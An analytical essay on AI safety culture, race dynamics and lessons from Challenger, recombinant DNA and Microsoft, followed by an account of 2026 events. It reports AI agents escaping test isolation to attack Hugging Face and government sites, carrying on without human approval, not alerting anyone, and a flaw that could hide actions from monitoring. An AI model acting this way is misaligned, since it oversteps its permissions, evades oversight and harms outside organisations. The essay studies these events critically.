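Researchers who worried about catastrophe built their own institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four of the settings where this community forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, find forum advice on which career would do the most good, take a job at an AI company, and read safety papers on the same forum. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another, so members come to share moral convictions as well as methods. They trace many of the ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations.

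Safety researchers' separation from the rest of the field has made it easier for other AI researchers to ignore their subject. Krueger has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A paper that appears only on a forum will reach few of the researchers who doubt its premises. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped collaboration across more than 6,000 papers and found a division even between AI safety and AI ethics, which both study AI's harms. Researchers in each mostly worked within their own field.

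Outsiders also have some reason for distrust. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the AI safety community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the danger that its members will all think alike. Transformer makes a similar criticism and discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also one of the largest funders of AI safety.

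The community also talks to outsiders. Ahmed and colleagues stress that its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' support for safety work rose while the community's separate institutions were growing. This separation probably made detailed arguments harder to come across without stopping general concern from spreading.

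### Who is most certain about a technology?

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people most confident in the evidence on accuracy were those who supported the missile programme or used its results but had not produced the evidence themselves. The engineers who had produced it were less confident because they knew how many assumptions it contained. Opponents of the missiles, and people committed to a rival weapon such as the bomber, doubted it most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the most confident group occupies a dip, which gave MacKenzie the title of a later chapter, *The Certainty Trough* (1998).

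Information about uncertainty can get lost as results pass from one group to another. In *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of infectious disease modellers, one modeller described how hard it is to persuade a policymaker to use a model while admitting that the model is wrong. Some modellers feared that officials would ignore good advice if they were fully open about the uncertainty. An official who hears a version that leaves out the uncertainty may then be more confident in the result than the modeller who calculated it.

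In AI, the equivalent of MacKenzie's confident users would be product engineers and managers who build on another company's model. They see its test scores but not the failed training runs or the arguments over how to grade it. The surveys of AI researchers cannot be used to test whether these people are as confident as MacKenzie's users, since they mostly sampled people who write papers. MacKenzie's curve was a sketch based on one military technology. It also concerned whether missiles would work as promised, and someone can be sure that a model will process invoices correctly without holding any view on extinction.

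### Responsibility divided among many hands

When many people contribute to a product, it may be nobody's job to ask what the whole product could do. Kroll and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. For example, an AI agent might pay suppliers' invoices. One company trained the model, another team connected it to email, an engineer let it change bank details, and a clerk at the customer's office approves its payments. A fraudster emails the agent a new account number, the agent accepts it, and the clerk approves a payment that looks normal. The company, the team, the engineer and the clerk can each truthfully say that their own part worked as specified.

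Divided responsibility can produce the same behaviour as impatience. Suppose 100 hours of testing now would save five teams 60 hours each. The testing is worthwhile for the company because it saves 300 hours in total. But a team that has to do all the testing itself would put in 100 hours to save itself only 60, so it declines. The engineer who kept postponing her safety work made the same choice because the benefit was years away, but these teams may not discount the future at all. They need a manager who decides whether to test based on the hours saved across all five teams.

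Companies can also shift responsibility onto whoever is closest to the accident. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had failed too. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame as a car's bodywork absorbs a collision. Kroll and colleagues add that people are generally poor at supervising automation, because they lose concentration when not in control.

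Some companies avoid looking for hazards. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who worked on complex engineered systems or taught AI engineering. Formal hazard analysis, in which a team lists how a system could fail before building it, was mostly confined to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, teams often skipped it because it seemed slow and they were unsure how to do it. Fear of culpability had also discouraged organisations from looking, presumably because a company is easier to blame for a danger it has written down.

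The interviews describe smaller obstacles that no formal policy would reveal. One team left its designer out of discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". One company liked a new method of hazard analysis but found it too complicated for its schedule. More encouragingly, a company paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later occurred. The researchers approached 37 people to get eight interviews, which are too few to show how common any of this is. Two participants asked to see the questions in advance so they could check whether they had approval to answer.

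### Responsible but without authority

Many technology companies have appointed people to handle ethics, but the title alone does not give them the power to stop a release. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed such staff in Silicon Valley and found that they had to fit their work to their employers' beliefs in market success and technical solutions. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners, who said their organizations lacked accountability and made decisions mainly in reaction to outside pressure.

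Ordinary engineers report similar limits. *It's about power* (David Gray Widder and colleagues, 2023) collects the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, partly because of their employers' incentives and partly because they could not afford to lose their jobs. More training in recognising ethical problems would not have helped these people much, because they had already recognised them.

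This research is mostly about near-term harm such as bias, surveillance and military use. Someone worried about catastrophic risk would probably have a harder time, because they could not point to an injured customer or a newspaper story.

*From Inside*, staff testimony from 2026, reports that employees earn more praise for building models than for urging caution, which is a subtler pressure. Praise is hard to measure from outside a company, and people who speak up are rarely a random sample of their colleagues. A company could check the claim by comparing its promotion records for engineers who shipped products on time and engineers who found good reasons for delay.

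Two former OpenAI employees gave similar accounts of publishing there. One told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. He said this affected which projects people would take on. The other, a former researcher, said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Both spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge their motives. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but he doubted that this would be as easy now.

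The companies have an answer to part of this criticism. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need access to such systems to study them. AI companies also say that if cautious developers stopped, less careful ones would take the lead. Transformer calls this "safety-washing", but the first argument has some merit, since nobody can test how a frontier model behaves without having one. Kroll and colleagues add, in the companies' favour, that they are under pressure to take safety seriously because leading AI experts can choose their employer, and some leave companies they consider unserious about it.

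These replies defend the decision to build advanced AI. They don't explain why a company that has made that decision should give less credit to a researcher who finds a reason for delay than to one who improves the product.

### The race argument in numbers

The claim that somebody less careful would take the lead is a race argument, and a simple game shows when it holds. Companies A and B can each release a product now or delay it for safety tests. The market is worth 20 billion dollars. If both make the same choice, they get 10 billion each. If only one delays, it gets 4 billion and the other gets 16 billion. The chance of a disaster is 1 per cent if both delay, 5 per cent if only one does and 10 per cent if neither does. A disaster costs each company 40 billion, whoever caused it.

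The table gives each company's expected profit in billions of dollars. For example, if A rushes alone, it expects 16 − 0.05 × 40 = 14.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 9.6, B: 9.6 | A: 2, B: 14 |
| **A rushes** | A: 14, B: 2 | A: 6, B: 6 |

A earns more by rushing, whether B is careful (14 billion instead of 9.6) or rushes (6 billion instead of 2). The same is true for B. Both therefore rush and earn 6 billion each, although each would earn 9.6 billion if both were careful. This can happen even if both companies understand the risk and care about it. If an engineer warns A's managers that rushing is dangerous, they may correctly reply that slowing down alone would cost the company 4 billion.

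The result depends on the size of the loss. If a disaster cost each company more than 150 billion dollars, each would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did. Someone who expects a disaster to kill her should presumably count it as a very large loss, so the game does not easily explain why people who fear extinction would rush.

It can explain this if they think their own choice hardly matters. Suppose other companies are rushing anyway, and one more adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster. For the same extra 6 billion dollars in sales, rushing then pays unless the loss from a disaster would exceed 6 trillion dollars. Elon Musk, who had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had started an AI company because he had concluded that AI was happening with or without him, and he would "rather be a participant."

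The game also leaves out harm to the public, which is not part of the companies' 40 billion dollars, so a choice that is profitable for both may be terrible for other people. With these numbers, rules that imposed a penalty of more than 4.4 billion dollars for rushing would make caution the better option for each company. Caution could also become the better option if the companies expected to face the same decision many times, because each could stay careful as long as the other did and rush permanently after any breach. This works if they can see each other's safety tests and each values the next round at least 55 per cent as much as the current one, but fails if they believe that whoever wins this round will win permanently.

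Finally, the game assumes that caution loses customers, but large internet companies have found that it sometimes keeps them. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, in which a company decides in advance how much failure it will accept. A service that promises to work 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up this "error budget", engineers can delay new features until the service is stable, and managers who overrule them face consequences within the company. Customers notice an outage within minutes and may leave, but they can't see a small increase in the chance of catastrophe, so they don't punish a company for it.

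Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, among the sternest critics of AI companies, think that people make too much of the AI race. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that when OpenAI began, its founders did not cite competition with China as their reason for starting it. They put more weight on optimism, on beliefs that people state but don't feel, and on people getting used to extreme odds. They recall that in 2015 anyone who seriously predicted extinction got puzzled looks. They suspect that executives found it easier to mention the danger and move on, which made them sound visionary without committing them to anything.

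The supplement compares the risk from AI with the risk engineers accept for bridges. Engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong with AI at between 10 and 25 per cent. Even 10 per cent is 10,000 times the bridge engineers' limit. But bridge engineers can draw on thousands of earlier bridges, while Amodei's estimate is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. He would have sounded less alarming if he had given no number, but he would also have told people less.

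### How NASA came to accept a warning sign

Yudkowsky and Soares write of a "cultural normalization of extreme risk". The sociologist Diane Vaughan described something more specific when she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off and all seven people on board died. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape.

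In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. She found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, and had come to accept damaged O-rings through years of decisions that seemed reasonable at the time. She called this the normalisation of deviance. It followed a sequence that repeated itself:

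1. Engineers found a sign of danger. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas had eaten into an O-ring, which the design did not allow for.
2. They formally recognised that the risk was higher than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence. Tests and calculations indicated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and there was a second ring behind it.
4. They officially accepted the risk, and some erosion became part of what they expected.
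5. The shuttle flew and came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement.

When worse damage appeared, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. A shuttle launched after unusually cold weather in January 1985 came back with soot behind one of the first rings. Some engineers began to suspect the cold, but they did not expect such low temperatures again soon.

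On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius). NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. The engineers' charts did not help their case, because they showed damaged O-ring seals on both warm and cool flights and left out the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later included all the flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 at 66 degrees or above and on all 4 of the colder ones.

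Writers still disagree about how much pressure mattered. Kroll and colleagues emphasise that a few engineers had warned repeatedly about the cold, and that pressure at both NASA and the contractor kept their warnings from prevailing. Protecting dissenters might have saved the crew if pressure was the main cause, but if Vaughan is right, the greater danger came earlier, when nobody was dissenting because the evidence for accepting erosion looked sound. Seventeen years later, after insulating foam had struck earlier flights without destroying them, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and then reformed its safety organisation.

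Normalisation of deviance requires a standard to deviate from. AI researchers who exchange estimates of the chance of doom are used to a frightening idea, but they are not accepting a measured fault. A closer parallel to normalisation of deviance would be a company that forbids its AI agents to contact outside servers, finds that one has done so harmlessly, and then raises the number of contacts that triggers an investigation.

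### Near misses that feel like successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that people often take a near miss as reassurance rather than a warning. Participants, some of whom worked for NASA, judged a manager who had taken shortcuts on an unmanned space mission. They rated him about as highly when the mission survived by luck as when nothing went wrong, and lower when the same decisions ended in failure.

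In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might wreck it. People who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed felt the danger was lower and were more likely to drive than those without this information.

A good record can be a sound reason to feel safer, especially if the original estimate of the danger was a guess, but luck is a poor reason. Suppose an engineer thinks her AI agent tries to leave its isolated test environment in either 1 per cent or 10 per cent of runs, with both rates equally likely. On the next run it tries to leave, and an expired password happens to stop it. If she takes the attempt into account, she should now be about 91 per cent confident in the higher rate. If she records only that no harm occurred, and assumes that half of all attempts fail anyway, her confidence in the higher rate falls from 50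 to 49 per cent, and she feels very slightly safer.

In later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Most of the decisions were about imagined situations, without a product deadline or a career at stake. A real deadline would probably make the first, more comforting view more tempting.

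### How far do past disasters resemble AI?

Kroll and colleagues identify six organisational failures that recur in accidents from nuclear power to banking. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act, so such disasters are not freak events. The table gives the main examples.

| Failure | Past cases | How it may appear in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
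| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Talk of a race; unfinished products become infrastructure |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Legal and publicity staff screen research on harms |
| Safe parts in an unsafe system | Chernobyl, cybersecurity failures | Developers rely on filters without examining the whole system |
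| Passing responsibility down | The Uber crash, Air France flight 447 | A human supervisor takes the blame |

Silicon Valley Bank shows how an organisation can detect a danger and then disregard it. Its risk department ran a test that showed the bank could be in trouble if interest rates rose, and responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. An AI company whose new model fails a test could similarly disregard the result by deciding that the test was unrealistic.

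Other evidence supports some of the parallels with AI. The former OpenAI employees' accounts fit the description of a company that screens bad news, and Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees described time pressure and a fear of culpability. The point that safe parts don't guarantee a safe system also bears on Yann LeCun's claim that OpenAI's agents escaped because their sandboxes were badly designed. Better sandboxes would help, but an agent might still cause harm through a combination of permitted actions. For other entries, such as safety reviewers' lack of a veto, Kroll and colleagues offer little evidence of how common the problem is in AI companies.

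Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself, particularly when these draw attention away from systems already in use, so they would not use their list to argue about extinction. Their organisational lessons do not depend on this view, because a company that punishes bad news will hear less about both biased software and agents that disobey their operators.

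The comparison has two more serious limits. NASA's engineers agreed that losing a shuttle would be a disaster, and they could test O-rings in the cold and learn from 24 earlier flights. AI developers disagree about whether loss of control is a real possibility, and, as Krueger notes, no safe experiment can settle whether a system would kill everyone. Even honest, unhurried people in a well-run company could therefore misjudge the risk.

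The other limit is that Kroll and colleagues studied only organisations that had disasters, where they found rush, bad incentives and silence. Many organisations with the same faults never have a disaster, and the study left them out, just as Thiokol's charts left out the flights with undamaged rings. To find out how much these faults raise the risk, researchers would have to compare the number of serious incidents and near misses at AI companies with and without them. They would need companies to report near misses honestly, including those that a company with a "no bad news" culture would be most likely to hide.

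## What happens when the risk reaches daily work?

In 1974 molecular biologists postponed some experiments before the work had harmed anyone. Microsoft changed how it wrote software in 2002, after worms had spread through hundreds of thousands of computers running its programs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Microsoft's position, because their AI agents had already broken into other organisations' systems.

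### Biologists stop before any harm

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and called Berg to object. He feared that the altered bacteria might escape and carry the virus's genes into people. Berg could not rule this out, so he postponed the experiment.

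Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to move genes into bacteria fairly easily, so many laboratories could soon try what Berg had put off. In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. They asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a bacterium. The signatories acknowledged that they were judging a potential danger and had little data on whether it was real.

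Researchers seem to have kept to the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated hazard. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in 1976. Biologists who wanted NIH money had to assign each experiment to one of four levels of physical containment, use weakened bacteria for the more hazardous work, and answer to a safety committee at their institution. The feared infections never appeared, and the NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s.

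The biologists had advantages that AI companies lack. Their letter named particular experiments, so researchers knew which ones to avoid. The signatories did this kind of research themselves, and a leak would probably have infected laboratory staff first. The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored its guidelines. Hardly any company yet sold products made with the technique, so scientists who delayed their work lost some papers but no market share.

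### Microsoft stops after the worms

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 350,000 computers in one day through a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many customers had not installed it. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, told all employees in an email that when they faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security".

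The next month Microsoft halted most work on new Windows features. About 8,500 people took security training and then searched their own code and designs for weaknesses. This took roughly two months instead of the planned one. In 2004 the company made a permanent version of the process mandatory for its main products. Each team had to write down how an attacker might abuse its software, run automated checks on the code, and pass a final security review before release. Security work was now part of the schedule, and an engineer who skipped it could delay the product.

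Steven Lipner and Michael Howard, who helped run the programme, later reported that in its first year Windows Server 2003 had needed fewer than half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000. They had an interest in a good result, and a worm called Blaster still spread through Windows computers in August 2003.

The harm at Microsoft had already happened and customers were angry, so nobody there had to imagine it or estimate its probability. Gates could also order the change without asking rivals to make it too, and his programmers already knew what many of the flaws looked like and how to remove them. AI companies in 2026 had the same kind of evidence as Gates, but they feared that rivals would overtake them if they stopped, and nobody knew how to reliably give a highly capable agent the same goals as its operators.

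### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity test that should have kept them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to its August technical report.

OpenAI then invited two non-profits to investigate: METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reports that they found a larger and more serious attack than OpenAI had first described. One agent led it and about 700 others followed. Some agents noted that people had not approved what they were doing, but carried on. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

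This surprised even people who had worried about AI for years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, had expected agents to be more selfish and to report one another. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist and her colleague on the investigation, acknowledged its limits, half-jokingly calling it a "slop-vestigation" because the team had relied so heavily on AI systems to work out what had happened.

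The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Kokotajlo and others thought this was much more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI published few details about it and did not invite outsiders to investigate.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents, during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The company at first attributed these more to operational failures than to alignment failures. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Anthropic found a fourth incident in September and changed its emphasis. The company now said that the faulty tests had given the models an opportunity, but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to take it.

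### A staff letter

On 28 July, twelve days after Hugging Face's disclosure, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. The statement therefore asks the US government to support international work on technical methods and governance that would let the world control how fast AI systems take over AI research, but it does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

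On the first day there were 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Fortune (2026), and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

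A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved the list and its comments on the first day. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Google employs well over 100,000 people, though most do not build AI models. Nearly a quarter of all signatories (267) withheld their names, even though chief executives and chief scientists had signed openly.

Seventy people added comments, which show that people with very different beliefs signed. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building such systems without international governance "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google believed that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

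### From August to December

Both companies stopped some work while they investigated. In "Improving our alignment and security efforts", a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. It also transferred about 150 engineers as part of its response. Reassigning that many people disrupts a company far more than letting them sign a letter, because their other projects slow down.

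OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Grace Atwood of Anthropic had described this pattern in her comment on the July letter, writing that safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race again".

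Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 7, according to Nolan, or September 8, according to NPR. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had signed the July letter. He thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two senior colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what he said but did not resign. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

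On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Eight days later a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted the pause as the company's second in three months. OpenAI also delayed its next model after researchers raised concerns during internal tests.

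The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to block internet access and to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

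Eleven days is short compared with the biologists' seven months or Microsoft's two months. But the comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, because it stopped its most valuable work while its competitors could continue theirs.

Also on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The company says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The three say it never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Wang had signed the July letter and commented that she worried about companies' default incentives.

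Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, but the dismissals may have affected other staff either way. According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers feared that how OpenAI talked about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to speak up about safety. If so, a later fall in open dissent at OpenAI would not show that its staff had become less worried.

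David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the same time over the company's culture. MK's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of his essay, reports his complaint that the company rushes from one launch to the next and cannot take the care safety needs.

Some people outside the largest companies reconsidered their plans too. At a picnic between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, a reporter for Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) met Matthew Khoriaty, who had turned down a job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year to take a safety fellowship that paid a third as much. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, was having doubts about starting a PhD. The couple of dozen people at the picnic had all come to discuss slowing AI down, so their choices don't show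 what most engineers did.

The debate continued after the immediate shock. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that a November METR report on how fast AI was speeding up AI research led many people to expect powerful systems sooner. He thought many had changed their forecasts too much, partly to make up for changing them too little before. According to his *AI #195*, Coxon pledged to donate his equity that same month, and Anthropic went public on a day when protesters had planned to gather at the company. By December, Amodei had published a second essay on pacing, which set out what he thought AI legislation should contain (*AI #197*).

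### Bias or learning?

People give recent events extra weight, so concern would probably have risen after July even if the incidents had revealed nothing new. But anyone who learned something alarming from them should also have become more concerned. A rise in concern fits both explanations, so the useful question is whether concern rose by the right amount.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to check:

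new odds = old odds × L

where L is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

An engineer might give a 5 per cent chance to the claim that companies using present methods will permanently lose control of their AI systems within twenty years. Suppose she thinks something like the Hugging Face attack had a 40 per cent chance of happening by July 2026 if the claim is true, and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. The ratio of these chances, L, is 4. Her old odds were 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Her new odds are 4 to 19, a probability of 4 ÷ 23, or about 17 per cent. Her estimate has more than tripled, but she still thinks the claim is probably false.

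The table shows how the result changes with her starting point and with L.

| Belief before | L = 1.2 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 9% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 17% | 34% |
| 20% | 23% | 50% | 71% |

Much of the argument after July was about the value of L. Someone who thinks that any capable program in a badly isolated test would have done the same should choose a value close to 1, and can reasonably keep her earlier view. A value close to 1 is harder to defend for someone who knows that hundreds of agents joined the attack, that some of them noted the lack of human approval, and that none warned anybody. But those details do not settle the value, because agents could behave like this in 2026 and still become controllable once engineers had studied the failure.

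The formula also shows how the engineer could overreact. If she jumped from 5 to 60 per cent, she would need to explain why the attack was more than 28 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. She could also go too far by counting related incidents as if they were independent. Giving Anthropic's break-ins a separate L of 4 would take her to 46 per cent. But both companies' incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests whose isolation had failed, so knowing about one company's incidents made the other's less surprising whether or not the claim is true. With an L of 1.5 for Anthropic's incidents, she would reach 24 per cent.

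Quiet periods should also count as evidence, because someone who grows more worried after every incident but never less worried when nothing happens will end up alarmed whatever the actual risk. If the engineer had reached July 2026 without any such incident, her estimate would have fallen from 5 to 3.4 per cent under the same assumptions.

That calculation assumes that incidents become public, which is doubtful. NPR reports that outside researchers found what was probably a separate group of OpenAI agents, active on the open internet since May, and concluded that OpenAI appeared to have known about the group without disclosing it. California requires companies to report "critical" AI incidents, but OpenAI's did not meet the threshold. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research says that people must currently rely on developers to assess such events thoroughly and report them honestly, and that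 developers have recently done neither. Because incidents may go unreported, an engineer should lower her estimate of the risk by less after a year with no reported incidents.

Some reactions look more like learning than fright because they involved changing a specific belief. Anthropic revised its explanation after examining its incidents more closely. Kokotajlo found he had been wrong about how agents would treat one another. Kapoor and Narayanan lowered their confidence that companies would take basic precautions. General statements of alarm are harder to assess because they don't show what the speaker expected beforehand.

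### What else changed in 2026

The attack may not have been the main reason for the staff letter. Of the people who commented on the letter, only Walker Smith of Meta is known to have cited the attack, although others mentioned cyberattacks in general. Several wrote instead about their own jobs being automated. Alex Cloud of Anthropic recalled that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for additions, but now he gave Claude general instructions and it ran the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of training Anthropic's models, wrote that AI did more of the work every month, including designing experiments and analysing the results.

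The risk reached these people's daily work without any accident. An engineer who doubts that AI could speed up AI research may find a forecast easier to dismiss than a speedup in her own work. But such experience can also mislead. A researcher who now codes five times faster may overlook other bottlenecks, such as waiting for computing power, that have hardly changed.

AI systems were also becoming more capable. Coxon told NPR that his concerns came from seeing firsthand how fast they were improving while nobody yet knew how to control them. According to Hall, Coxon told Wired that incidents such as the July attack had helped spur him to speak out, but stressed that the problem was broader. If capabilities and incidents both increased over the same months, their effects can't be separated by looking at when people signed or resigned.

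Many of those who spoke out had held their views for years. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, commenting on the letter, pointed to an essay on restraining AI development that he had published in March, four months before the attack. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei had all put the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Such people may have become more willing to speak, or more people may have been listening. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter would establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Nathan and Hyams' interviewees had each thought they were exceptions among indifferent colleagues. A public list of more than a thousand names could correct that impression without changing anybody's estimate of the danger.

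Companies may also have commercial reasons to support a slowdown. In the earlier game between companies A and B, each earned more when both were careful, so a selfish company could support a joint slowdown even if it did not fear a catastrophe. Rules on the most advanced systems might also protect the leading companies from cheaper rivals. Willison discusses the letter alongside a dispute from the same month over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic had not joined a statement supporting these models and had called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed the July letter while warning against regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage.

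Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to 2 trillion dollars, and some observers suspected that talk of extinction was meant to advertise how powerful its products were. That could explain some statements, since a company might profit from being seen as brilliant and dangerous. But it is hard to see what a company gains when one of its senior researchers says publicly that it has no plan for controlling superintelligence.

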